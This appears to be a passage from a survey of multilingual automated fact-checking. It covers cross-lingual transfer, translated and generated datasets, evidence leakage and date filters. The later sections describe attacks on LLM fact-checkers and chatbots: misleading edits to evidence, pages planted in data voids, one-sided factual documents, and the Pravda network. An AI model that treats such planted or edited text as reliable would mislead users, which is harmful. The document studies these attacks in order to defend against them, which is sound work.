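| False | 39% | 38% | 47% | 44% |
| Hard to categorise | 3% | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| Other | 2% | 2% | under 1% | 2% |

### Why scores fall on new sources and languages

Gupta and Srikumar's best mBERT verifier had a macro-F1 of 41.9% on familiar sources, 15.4% on new sources and 16.0% on new languages. The score fell sharply when the source changed, but did not fall further when the language changed too. Using the stronger XLM-R, Shcharbakova and colleagues later found a smaller drop for new sources and a further, modest drop for new languages.

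One reason is that the early model mostly learned what each site's claims look like. On familiar sources, it scored 38.2% without any evidence, 38.9% with the search snippets and 37.5% with random snippets. A model can reach such scores without evidence if a site often debunks the same politician or kind of hoax, but those patterns are of little use on another site. Adding details such as the site's name raised the score on familiar sources to 41.9% and slightly lowered it on new ones.

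Differences in labels between sites cause errors that better knowledge of the language can't fix. The German site Correctiv rated a claim that Muslim prayers are compulsory in Catholic schools "mostly false". A site without that label would have to call the same claim false or misleading, and a verifier can't infer from the claim which scale applies. The new-source test has no claims labelled "mostly true" or "mostly false", although the training set has 2,228. If the scoring software still averages over all seven labels, those two count as zero and even a perfect verifier scores only 5/7, or 71%. A team that needs only Supported, Refuted and NEI can avoid some of these problems by merging X-FACT's labels before training, though "partly true" doesn't clearly fit any of the three.

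The language matters too, because a model trained on little Sinhala text represents Sinhala claims poorly. But adding training claims in a language that the model represents well doesn't always help. When Gupta and Srikumar added 12,311 English claims from PolitiFact, two versions of their verifier each lost about 2 points on new languages. They suspect this happened because the added claims were political.

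### Borrowed claims or local ones

Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023) built *XFEVER* by translating FEVER into six languages, which kept the source of the claims the same across languages. They compared verifiers trained only on the English claims with verifiers trained on translated ones. Multilingual models could handle the new languages, but scores varied by language and were somewhat lower than in English. These results show how well a verifier handles a new language when the topics and labelling rules stay the same, which is rarely the case in a real newsroom.

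In *Cross-Lingual Learning vs. Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2024), Cekinel, Karagoz and Çöltekin collected 3,238 claims, with evidence, from three Turkish fact-checking organisations and used them to test transfer. According to Shcharbakova and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama 2 on the Turkish claims worked better than transferring from English, although English examples helped. The X-FACT results suggest that this is because a model trained on local claims learns about local topics and rating habits as well as the language.

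Llama 2 dates from 2023, and examples in the target language may help less with models that cover more languages. In 2026, *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* tested a related task, deciding whether a Wikipedia sentence needs a citation. 500 Albanian examples raised the accuracy of mBERT, an older model, by 11.47 points. Small LLMs already trained on the task in English gained less than 1 point on average from further training in the target language.

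How well transfer works also depends on the task. *Cross-lingual Transfer Learning for Check-worthy Claim Identification over Twitter* (2022) found that mBERT identified tweets worth checking in Arabic, English and Turkish at least as well without training examples in the target language as with them. This task probably depends less on local facts than deciding whether a claim is true. For verdicts, AfrIFact is the more relevant recent test. On it, fine-tuning AfriqueQwen-14B on 2,328 claims helped less than including three solved examples in the prompt.

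Vykopal and colleagues also note in their survey that fine-tuning a separate model for each language can work well for that language, but the models are expensive to maintain and learn nothing from related languages. A team with few claims in each language is usually better off training one model on several languages together.

### What translated training data brings along

The claims in a labelled English dataset can be translated in a day, but equivalent evidence in the new language is harder to find. Drchal, Ullrich and colleagues (2023), in *Pipeline and Dataset Generation for Automated Fact-checking in Almost Any Language*, describe their earlier attempt to build a Czech version of the FEVER dataset. They translated the claims and matched the English evidence pages to Czech Wikipedia. Many pages had no Czech counterpart, so only 127,328 of the 185,445 claims could be kept. Some of those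 claims may still be labelled Supported even though the Czech article leaves out the fact that supported them in English.

Translating the evidence as well avoids that mismatch, but translation errors remain. In a small check of such a dataset, Drchal found wrong labels on 7 of 46 readable Refuted claims in Czech and 2 of 49 in English. This method also works only for the verifier, because a retriever has to learn to reject wrong texts, and training one requires translating a large part of the collection.

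*Turkish Multimodal Video Fact-Checking* (2026), a newer dataset, started with claims from the Turkish fact-checker Teyit, which rates almost all the claims it covers False. To get more True claims, it added some translated from the American site Snopes, after filtering out purely American topics with more than 150 keywords and then an LLM. As a result, nearly every translated claim was True and nearly every originally Turkish one was False, so a model could get the verdict just by recognising translated text.

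The developers then translated a similar number of False claims from Snopes, so translated wording no longer indicates a verdict. But claims originally written in Turkish are still nearly always False. A complete fix would need True claims by Turkish writers.

### Generating claims: the Czech-led pipeline

Drchal and colleagues' 2023 pipeline generates claims from texts already written in the target language. One of their examples is a Czech Wikipedia paragraph about the warship USS *Indianapolis*. It says that searchers found the wreck in the Philippine Sea on 19 August 2017, and that a memorial opened in the city of Indianapolis on 2 August 1995. The software works like this:

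1. A name recogniser marks the names, places and dates in the paragraph, such as 19 August 2017.
2. A question model writes a question with that answer: when did searchers find the wreck?
3. A claim model turns the question and answer into a statement, which gets the label Supported.
4. To make a Refuted claim, the software swaps in something of the same type from the same paragraph. The wreck now turns up on 2 August 1995.
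5. To make an NEI claim, it starts from a name in another paragraph of the article, but keeps the original paragraph as evidence. One result is a claim about the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, which the paragraph about the wreck can't settle.

The question and claim models are versions of mT5-large, a multilingual text generator. Drchal and colleagues trained the question model on pairs of questions and answers, using machine-translated pairs for Czech and Polish and an existing native dataset for Slovak. For the claim model, they translated 71,054 English examples into all three languages. A team has to translate these two datasets only once per language and can then generate claims from any collection in that language.

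They generated 353,736 claims in each of four languages (Czech, English, Polish and Slovak), divided equally among the three labels. They fine-tuned XLM-R as the verifier and ColBERTv2 as the retriever. For each claim, they trained the retriever to rank the source paragraph above 31 wrong paragraphs that BM25 had ranked highly. The table gives the verifier's macro-F1 and the retriever's mean reciprocal rank over the first ten results, in percent. "Own" means training on one language, and "all" means training on all four.

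| Language | Verifier, own | Verifier, all | BM25 | Retriever, own | Retriever, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 77.8 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| English | 85.0 | 85.9 | 74.0 | 79.2 | 81.3 |
| Polish | 82.7 | 83.7 | 66.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 |
| Slovak | 82.0 | 84.2 | 82.5 | 84.9 | 85.3 |

Training on all four languages also quadrupled the number of claims. When Drchal and colleagues kept that number constant, mixing languages still raised the verifier's score by 3.5 points in Czech and 1.1 in Slovak, but lowered it by about half a point in English and Polish. Retrieval scores can't be compared between languages because English Wikipedia has more than 40 times as many paragraphs as Slovak Wikipedia.

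These good scores are for generated claims. On claims that people had written for FEVER, the Czech verifier scored 46.8%, against 75.2% for one trained on translated FEVER claims. In English the figures were 54.1% and 84.7%. The retriever trained on generated claims also lost its advantage. Drchal judged the top two results from searches of all of Wikipedia for 100 FEVER claims in each language, and BM25 did better than the trained retriever in both Czech and English.

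Faulty training claims are part of the problem. Drchal examined 50 Czech claims for each label. Of the Refuted ones, 24% were malformed, and 34% of the rest had the wrong label, so only about half were usable. The wrong labels come mainly from step 4, because the replacement may also be a correct answer. According to one paragraph, the musicians Bogert and Appice had joined Beck to form a band. Replacing "Bogert" with "Appice" produced another true claim, which was wrongly labelled Refuted.

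Another problem showed up when six journalists from AFP, Demagog.cz and Czech Radio tried the system. All the generated claims were full sentences with a capital letter and a full stop, and the retriever did much worse on lower-case text without punctuation, which is how many social-media posts are written. The journalists also complained that the verifier gave contradictory verdicts on similar passages.

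"Almost any language" is optimistic, because the method needs a good name recogniser, usable machine translation and plenty of text. Drchal and colleagues tested it on English and three closely related Slavic languages, and Wolof has far fewer of these resources. LLMs can now write claims from a single prompt, which removes the need for separate question and claim models, but the labels may still be wrong. For AfrIFact, GPT-4.1 only suggested questions, and people wrote the claims.

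### Translating the claim into English

Translating each claim into English at test time requires no training data in the claim's language. Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, tested how much this improved GPT-3.5's verdicts. They took fact-checks from a public collection and mapped 468 different ratings to four verdicts, from True to False. They then sampled up to 500 claims in each of 13 languages other than English and translated them with Google Translate. They ran GPT-3.5 on the original and translated claims, with and without Google search results, excluding results from the fact-checking sites in the collection. The table gives F1 in percent for some of the languages.

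| Language | Original, no search | Translated, no search | Original, search | Translated, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 27.2 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 77.2 |
| Persian | 36.3 | 72.0 | 48.6 | 69.2 |
| Tamil | 51.6 | 67.7 | 34.9 | 63.0 |
| Azerbaijani | 15.6 | 42.3 | 33.2 | 43.4 |
| Indonesian | 79.6 | 87.5 | 73.4 | 77.3 |
| Portuguese | 64.3 | 77.0 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| Thai | 66.5 | 50.4 | 66.7 | 55.7 |

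Translation raised F1 in 12 of the 13 languages without search and in 10 with it. The average gain was about 14 points without search and 12 with it. In Telugu, search reduced the gain from 40 points to 7, perhaps because the evidence compensated for GPT-3.5's weak performance in Telugu. Thai is the main exception, but its sample had only 69 claims.

The accuracy results are less consistent. With search, translation lowered accuracy in five languages. In Hebrew, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 73.6% while F1 rose from 34.4% to 63.8%. The two measures can move in opposite directions when one verdict dominates the sample.

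Some results from 2026 agree with the GPT-3.5 study. Translation helped all three of Kumar and colleagues' LLMs on X-FACT's new languages, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports large gains for Greek and Romanian. Both studies used fairly small or older open models for at least some of these tests, so the gains may not carry over to the strongest LLMs. GPT-5.2 got about 80% of AfrIFact's African-language claims right without translating them, so translation could add at most about 20 points.

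Translation can also reduce accuracy when the answer depends on local knowledge. *CulturALL* (2026) tested LLMs on tasks set in particular cultures, though not on fact-checking. Accuracy was 36.4% with English translations of the prompts, about 8 points lower than with the originals. A verifier could likewise misjudge a translated Hausa post that depends on the local sense of "carry-over". A team can give the verifier both the original claim and the translation, but it should test whether this helps.

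### A Telugu dataset that began in English

In *Automatic Fact-checking in English and Telugu*, Chikkala, Vykopal and colleagues (2025) started with claims about Indian news. They edited 5,006 claims in English, since many entries in their main source were incomplete or weren't claims. Annotators added evidence pages, questions and answers, and a written justification for each verdict. The team translated everything into Telugu with Google Translate, and three native speakers made 31,465 corrections.

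Five LLMs were prompted to label each claim true or false in three settings: with no evidence, with documents found by an automatic search, and with text from the web pages that the annotators had listed. The search drew its documents from a 7-billion-parameter LLM and news feeds. The table gives F1 in percent, English first and then Telugu, and its scores for the search setting come from the more elaborate of two search systems.

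| Model | No evidence | Automatic search | Listed pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.2 / 43.0 | 61.2 / 44.3 | 86.1 / 80.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.1 / 70.7 | 59.4 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 80.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 57.0 / 49.2 | 59.3 / 55.5 | 84.1 / 73.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.7 / 57.4 | 63.8 / 50.8 | 83.2 / 78.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.2 / 48.5 | 60.1 / 49.8 | 70.8 / 50.8 |

Given the listed pages, which were in English, the larger models did nearly as well in Telugu as in English, or better, so they could evidently compare a Telugu claim with English evidence. Automatic search often made the results worse than using no evidence, which suggests that finding the right pages was a bigger obstacle than the language.

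The scores with listed pages may be too high. All but three of the 2,438 false claims came from fact-checking sites. If the listed pages include those fact-checks, the LLM only had to find the published verdict. Nearly all the true claims came from an Indian news dataset, so a verifier fine-tuned on the true and false claims together could learn to recognise a claim's source instead of checking the claim.

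Mixing languages can cause errors. A Telugu claim said that the defence minister had opened 44 bridges built by "BRO", India's Border Roads Organisation. The LLM misread the acronym as "brother" and produced the objection that the minister himself, not his brother, had opened the bridges. Chikkala and colleagues also warn that the corrected translations may differ in formality and topic from what Telugu speakers write themselves.

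### Hindi, Bengali and code-mixed text

Many people in India mix Hindi and English in one sentence and write both in the Latin alphabet. For *Towards Inclusive Fact-Checking* (2025), Pal, Jana and colleagues collected tweets written this way, along with headlines in English, Hindi and Bengali. For each claim, three LLMs wrote a paragraph of evidence and an annotator looked for a fourth in reputable sources. The annotators then chose the best paragraph without knowing which LLM wrote which, and labelled the claim-evidence pair Supported or Refuted.

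Because most headlines were true, the dataset had few Refuted pairs, so Pal and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite supporting evidence to contradict the claim. This didn't always work. In one example they print, the claim is that, according to India's home minister, the Congress party wants a separate law for the Gandhi family. In the rewritten evidence, the minister still says this but now approves of the idea. The evidence therefore supports the claim, but the pair is labelled Refuted.

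They tested on half of the 1,817 pairs and trained on the rest, plus another 967 English pairs written entirely by GPT-3.5. The encoders in the table processed the claim and the evidence separately. Scores are macro-F1 in percent.

| Method | English | Hindi | Bengali | Code-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching word sequences | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.6 | 56.3 |
| mDistilBERT | 85.2 | 64.8 | 76.2 | **78.2** |
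| XLM-R | **86.9** | 73.0 | 83.6 | 76.5 |
| MuRIL | 77.3 | 73.7 | 82.0 | 36.7 |
| IndicBERTv2 | 80.4 | **80.2** | **85.7** | 73.4 |

IndicBERTv2, an encoder for Indian languages, did best in Hindi and Bengali. But MuRIL, also trained on Indian languages, failed on code-mixed text because it labelled most supported claims as Refuted. A developer therefore can't assume that a model made for a region will handle the code-mixed text people there write online.

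The method in the first row uses an algorithm originally designed for comparing DNA sequences to find stretches of words that the claim and the evidence share. It ignores the meaning of both texts, so its score of about 70% in three languages suggests a problem with the data. The supporting evidence probably repeats more of the claim's wording than the rewritten evidence does, and the encoders may also be relying on this overlap.

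### What a test score can prove

The code-mixed test has only 162 pairs, which is too few to rank the leading models. From the published scores for each label, mDistilBERT got 127 pairs right and XLM-R got 124. The accuracy *p* of mDistilBERT is therefore 127/162, or 78.4%. For *n* test claims, an approximate 95% margin of error is:

- margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)
- 1.96 × √(0.784 × 0.216 / 162) = 0.063, or 6.3 points

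The true accuracy on similar claims could plausibly be from about 72% to 85%. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points would take about 1,600 pairs, ten times as many. XLM-R and mDistilBERT differ by three pairs, which could easily be chance. The abstract names XLM-R as the best model for code-mixed text, although mDistilBERT has the higher score in the results. MuRIL's failure is far too large to be chance.

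A larger test reduces this kind of error but doesn't make the claims more realistic. Drchal and colleagues' verifiers scored about 30 points lower on FEVER claims than on generated ones, even though both come from Wikipedia. A rumour in a Hausa chat group probably differs from a FEVER claim even more, since it may not name its subject clearly and there may be no page that settles it. Translated tests have a similar weakness because their topics come from English datasets, as in UrduFactCheck's search comparison.

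If a team can collect only a few hundred native claims, most of them are therefore best used as a test set, drawn from posts that people actually shared and labelled by local fact-checkers. With 300 claims and an accuracy near 78%, the margin of error is almost 5 points. That is too wide to choose between two similar encoders, but narrow enough to detect a gain as large as the 40 points from translation once seen with GPT-3.5 in Telugu. A few more claims, kept out of the test set, can serve as solved examples in the prompt.

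## When the evidence is missing, altered or planted

Even a verifier trained on good local claims can't refute a new rumour if no text contradicts it yet. Before the university issued its statement about the Emir of Kano, a search in any language would have found copies of the rumour but no denial. A written denial of a Wolof rumour about a village clinic may never appear, even if everyone at the clinic knows the truth.

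### How fact-checkers work without counter-evidence

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, examined how professional fact-checkers deal with this problem. They took 100 false or mostly false claims from the American sites PolitiFact and Snopes and set aside 25 that depended on things like doctored images or scam web pages. For the other 75, they identified the main way the fact-checkers had refuted each claim.

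| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the source or reasoning behind it doesn't support it | 35 |
| Found evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 |
| Traced it to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied on experts' statements | 1 |

One claim was that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. No document states that vaccine production will spare sharks, so the fact-checkers disproved the assumption behind the claim, which was that the vaccines contain squalene harvested from sharks.

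This method requires knowing what the claim was based on, which Glockner and colleagues call the source guarantee. A pipeline that searches with the words of the claim can't provide that guarantee. An article about squalene doesn't contradict a claim about sharks unless the reader knows the claim was based on the article. Even with a perfect retriever and verifier, a system that looks only for contradictions could therefore have refuted at most 20 of the 75 claims (27%).

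The sample is small, and an LLM that runs several searches can now do some of the tracing that 2022 pipelines couldn't. But PolitiFact and Snopes work in countries with plenty of official records online, so the share of claims that existing documents contradict is probably lower in northern Nigeria or rural Senegal.

Missing evidence still causes many errors in recent systems. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) classified the errors that a single-search system made across three datasets. With small collections chosen to include the right evidence, the system made 62 errors, and in 56 of them the verifier had complete evidence. With full collections, it made 90 errors. In 37 of these, the collection didn't contain the annotators' evidence, and in another 28 the search missed it. The annotators' evidence isn't always necessary, however. Of 60 claims for which the collection lacked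 at least one of the annotators' pages, more than a third still received correct verdicts.

### When the evidence gives away the verdict

After fact-checkers publish their findings, counter-evidence exists and a search engine can find it. This causes leakage in test data when a developer collects old claims from a fact-checking site and searches the web for evidence, because the search returns the article that settled each claim or other pages that repeat its conclusion. The verifier then only has to recognise the verdict, which it can't do for a new rumour that has no such article.

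According to *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), the leaked text in one PolitiFact dataset may contain the label itself, its definition or a strong hint. Removing fact-checking sites from the search results doesn't remove all of these hints. The dataset MultiFC, for example, has a claim that the singer Merle Haggard left his estate to an LGBT group, with a snippet from Pinterest that introduces the story with "Fake news reports that".

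Glockner and colleagues searched MultiFC for such phrases and for links to fact-checking sites. The search flagged 69.7% of the dataset's 16,244 false or misleading claims as having leaked evidence. They then checked by hand 100 flagged claims and 100 unflagged ones, and found leaked evidence for 97 of the flagged claims and 32 of the others. These figures suggest that about 77% of the false or misleading claims have leaked evidence.

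Only 15 of the 100 unflagged claims had refuting evidence that didn't come from a fact-check. For 40 of the 100, the search results included text that supported the claim, and in 35 of those cases the supporting text was misinformation. A search about a false claim may therefore return plenty of text that is nearly all wrong.

Glockner and colleagues tested whether models exploit leakage by fine-tuning the encoder BERT to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from the snippets without the claim. Its macro-F1 was 59.7% on claims with leaked evidence and 22.1% on the rest. Adding the claim raised the score on the rest only to 25.6%, so the model had learned very little about checking claims.

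They also surveyed ten datasets of real-world misinformation and found that every one had leaked evidence, insufficient evidence or both. X-FACT had both, which affects many of the multilingual results. Kumar and colleagues say SEEK builds its passages from full fact-checking articles, and they consider it an advantage that a passage keeps the article's final refutation. The high scores in Telugu with the annotators' listed pages may also reflect leaked evidence. These tests show that a model can use a fact-check in another language, but they don't show that it could have checked the claim on the day it appeared.

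### Date limits, stripped verdicts and old fact-checks

The most direct remedy is to exclude everything published after the claim. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), which introduced the dataset QuanTemp++, removes more than 150 fact-checking domains and limits the search to pages from before the claim's date.

Search engines don't reliably enforce date limits. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested date filters on about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes. On Google, at least one returned page contained major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and at least one gave the answer outright for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

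Some of these pages had an early publication date but were updated later. A database of missile launches dated 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023. Others had links to recent headlines beside an old article, or showed the wrong date. The leaks were judged by an LLM whose severity ratings matched human ratings 76% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the problem is too common for that to change the conclusion. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching stored copies of the web from before the cutoff. There may be few copies to search for languages that web archives cover thinly.

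Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured how much evidence published after a claim raises scores on AVeriTeC, whose annotators had used a date-limited search. They looked for a publication date on every evidence page and found a trustworthy date for only 40% of the answers. Of those answers, 18.8% came from pages published after the claim. They then gave Qwen3-14B either all the evidence or only the evidence they could date to before the claim, and asked it whether the claim was Supported or Refuted.

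| Claims | Number | Earlier evidence only | All evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence datable to before the claim | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| Some evidence datable to before the claim | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% |

In the first row, the model got no evidence under the date limit, so most of that gap reflects the value of having evidence. The second row's gap of about 3 points is a better estimate of the benefit of hindsight, but it is an upper bound because the date limit also removed older pages with no readable date. On QuanTemp++, where few pages came from after the claim, accuracy hardly changed. Leakage from later pages is therefore a modest problem in AVeriTeC and a serious one in MultiFC.

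A date limit also doesn't remove what a model learned in training. When Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B no evidence and hid the names in the claims, the share of true claims it classified as true fell from 42% to 13%. Its verdict on the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 changed from certainly true to certainly false. GPT-2-XL, whose training data predates nearly all the claims, became more likely to accept true claims when the names were hidden. This suggests that Qwen relied partly on news it had learned in training, and it probably learned much less about local figures such as a district official in Kano.

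*RAEGNet* (2026) allows facts that emerged after a story when the aim is to check the story in hindsight, but removes fact-checking pages, copies of the original story and any text that states a verdict. This suits a historian or a platform reviewing old posts. The task is still easier than checking a new rumour, because someone has already asked the right questions and published the answers.

Fact-checks are also good evidence when someone repeats an old claim. Glockner and colleagues accept that matching posts to earlier fact-checks is a useful task in its own right, but it is a mistake to use a score from that task to predict how a system will handle a new claim.

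### Shah's test of altered evidence

Evidence can also be present but damaged. In November 2026, Radhika Shah published *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, a test with 190 claims in each of four languages: English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was the fact-checking article about it, from which GPT-4o-mini had removed every sentence that stated or strongly implied the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles in four ways:

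- Random drop removes sentences at random.
- Targeted drop removes the sentences most similar to the claim.
- Misleading edit changes details in the sentences most similar to the claim.
- Replacement mix swaps sentences for unrelated ones in the same language.

Each method affected either 40% or 70% of the sentences it targeted. Two small LLMs from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave a verdict and an explanation. They could answer Supported, Refuted, Not Enough Evidence or Conflicting Evidence. In two further conditions, GPT-4o-mini translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English. These are the accuracy scores with undamaged evidence:

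| Language of the claim | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.00% | 58.42% |
| German | 70.53% | 63.68% |
| Greek | 24.74% | 46.84% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.21% | 51.05% |
| Romanian | 17.89% | 34.21% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.53% | 42.63% |

Misleading edits lowered Llama's scores the most. In English, its score fell from 80.00% to 22.11% with the milder edits and to 16.84% with the stronger ones, but only to 55.79% when 40% of the most relevant sentences were removed. In German, it fell from 70.53% to 30.53% with the milder edits, to 49.47% with random removal, and to 66.84% with unrelated sentences. An altered sentence can contradict the rest of the refutation, which a missing or irrelevant sentence leaves intact.

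These scores are a poor measure of overall accuracy, because the dataset has no Supported claims in these languages. Shah reports scoring only the Refuted claims and accepting only "Refuted" as a correct answer. Llama's German score doesn't quite fit this description, because it equals 134 of 190 claims and only 109 of the German claims were Refuted. The score probably counts every "Refuted" answer, including wrong ones. If so, a program that always answered "Refuted" would get 100%.

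The scoring also counts sensible answers as errors. If an edit makes the refuting sentence support the claim, a verifier that follows its evidence should stop answering "Refuted". If the key sentences are removed, "Not Enough Evidence" may be the right answer. The fall to 16.84% shows that whoever controls the evidence can control the verdict, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned badly.

In Shah's study, two stronger LLMs, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, rated each explanation on five qualities, including logic, use of evidence and political neutrality. With the stronger edits to the evidence, DeepSeek's average rating of Llama's English explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. Shah suggests that such ratings underestimate the damage, but the raters judged only how well the model had used the evidence it received, so a sound explanation based on altered evidence should still get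 a good rating. A convincing explanation therefore doesn't show that the evidence is unaltered.

Shah also concludes that the losses are larger in languages with fewer resources. In percentage points, this can't be true of Llama under the stronger edits, because it lost 63 points in English but started below 18 points in Romanian. Its main weakness in Greek and Romanian was that it rarely answered "Refuted", even with undamaged evidence.

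Translation helped Llama much more than Qwen. Llama gave 75 more "Refuted" answers in Greek and 62 more in Romanian, while Qwen gave only 8 and 16 more, and a gain of 8 in 190 could easily be chance. Shah doesn't specify whether the evidence was translated along with the claims, so the models may have understood the evidence better or only the claims. The four languages also have different sets of claims, so comparisons between them are less exact than comparisons between a claim and its own translation.

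Larger models would probably do much better on the undamaged evidence, since GPT-5.2 gets about 80% of verdicts right in African languages that have far less text than Greek or Romanian. Being larger is less likely to help when the evidence has been carefully edited, because a model with only one source has nothing to compare it with.

### Planted pages and one-sided sources

Someone who wants to mislead a fact-checking system can publish a new page, though they usually can't edit a newspaper's website. A planted page works best in a data void, a topic on which a search finds little or no reliable text. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published a single page on each of 56 such topics and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, and asking sceptical questions reduced this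 share only slightly.

Guerra and colleagues counted an appearance even when an answer cited the page with a warning or merely listed it, so an appearance isn't necessarily an endorsement. But only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the page carried a warning. A chatbot's fluent answer also hides the fact that one obscure site is the only source, which a reader could see in an ordinary list of search results.

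A planted document doesn't have to contain anything false. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added factual documents that argued for only one side to a collection on 210 controversial questions. Another LLM then labelled each answer as in favour (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and they averaged the labels:

- stance score = (answers in favour − answers against) / all answers that could be labelled

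Six answers in favour, three neutral and one against would score 0.5. When the added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a question, the scores of all four LLMs tested moved toward the stance of the added documents, and smaller shares caused smaller shifts.

Checking the retrieved documents sentence by sentence wouldn't reveal missing evidence, because each sentence can be true. The risk is greatest for claims that are accurate but misleading. If every retrieved page gives the number of deaths after a vaccination campaign and none gives the usual number of deaths, a verifier may well label a claim that the vaccine is dangerous as Supported.

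### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of suspected planting is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Sadeghi and Blachez (March 2025) reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and found that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims in 33% of answers. They concluded that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots rather than human readers. DW reported that some of its sites had only about 1,000 visitors a month.

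Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed this explanation. They put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 and repeated them from Britain and Switzerland, collecting 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 referred to a Pravda site. Nearly all of these 34 came from prompts about obscure details that reliable media hadn't covered. They argued that chatbots cite the network when nothing better is available, and that successful manipulation would have led chatbots to cite it on widely covered topics too.

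They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. The last criticism may be too strong. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* separates the answers into 33.5% that repeated the claims, 48.2% that debunked them and 18.2% that were inconclusive.

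The two explanations are compatible, as an article in Lawfare also suggests. A network that set out to fill gaps in search results would produce the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found. Their results are good evidence that the network has not corrupted chatbots' answers on every topic, but they can't show whether anyone filled the gaps on purpose.

Two later studies found rates above 5%. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) ("Study") reports that the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported or amplified claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under European Union sanctions, and 52% refuted them. In October 2026, Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Both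 models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers.

| Study | What the questions were about | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | A mix of well-known and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
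| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Topics chosen because reliable coverage was missing | About 70% |

The studies in the table used different models and different definitions of repeating a claim, so their results don't show that chatbots got worse. In its summary of the 2026 study, Global Disinformation Index writes that the models only "on occasion" repeated narratives "in their own voice" without context. The choice of questions probably explains much of the variation, and the highest rate came from topics that reliable media had ignored. Reliable media have also ignored many local subjects in Hausa or Wolof, so the gap exists there without anyone having to create it.

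### Defences before the verdict

The simplest defence is to rate sources and ignore the bad ones. The Global Disinformation Index proposes a regularly updated list of sites linked to hostile states. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes applying this idea to training data by removing the Pravda network and sites under European Union sanctions before training a model for European languages.

Lists of unreliable sites work against known networks but miss new sites. Content from a listed network can also reach a trusted site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources, and FEVER and many datasets modelled on it use Wikipedia as their evidence collection.

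In a low-resource language, unrated sources are the bigger problem. If nobody has rated the Hausa radio stations, a system that accepts only rated sources loses most of its local evidence, but a system that accepts unrated sources will also accept planted sites. A list of a few dozen local outlets, compiled by fact-checkers who know them, would probably help more than a large international list.

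Date filters are less effective against planted evidence than against leakage. They can exclude a page that appeared after the claim, but a careful manipulator publishes the planted page before the claim. A filter strict enough to exclude every new page would also exclude the university's denial. In live use, showing the dates to the verifier and the human checker makes more sense than discarding recent pages.

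Yang and colleagues address one-sided collections by balancing the evidence. A small model labels each retrieved document as for, against or neutral. The LLM then receives two documents for, two against and one neutral, with an instruction to avoid bias. This moved the average stance closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350 points at every level of planted evidence. Labelling 20 documents added only about 1.5% to the running time on a graphics card.

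Balancing the evidence suits questions of opinion better than questions of fact. For a claim that the Earth is flat, two documents on each side would make a settled question look open. Balancing also doesn't help when nobody has written a denial. A fact-checking system could still search actively for evidence on both sides, then let the verifier weigh whatever it finds. It should also count copies of one story as a single source, or a network of a hundred sites will look like a hundred independent sources.

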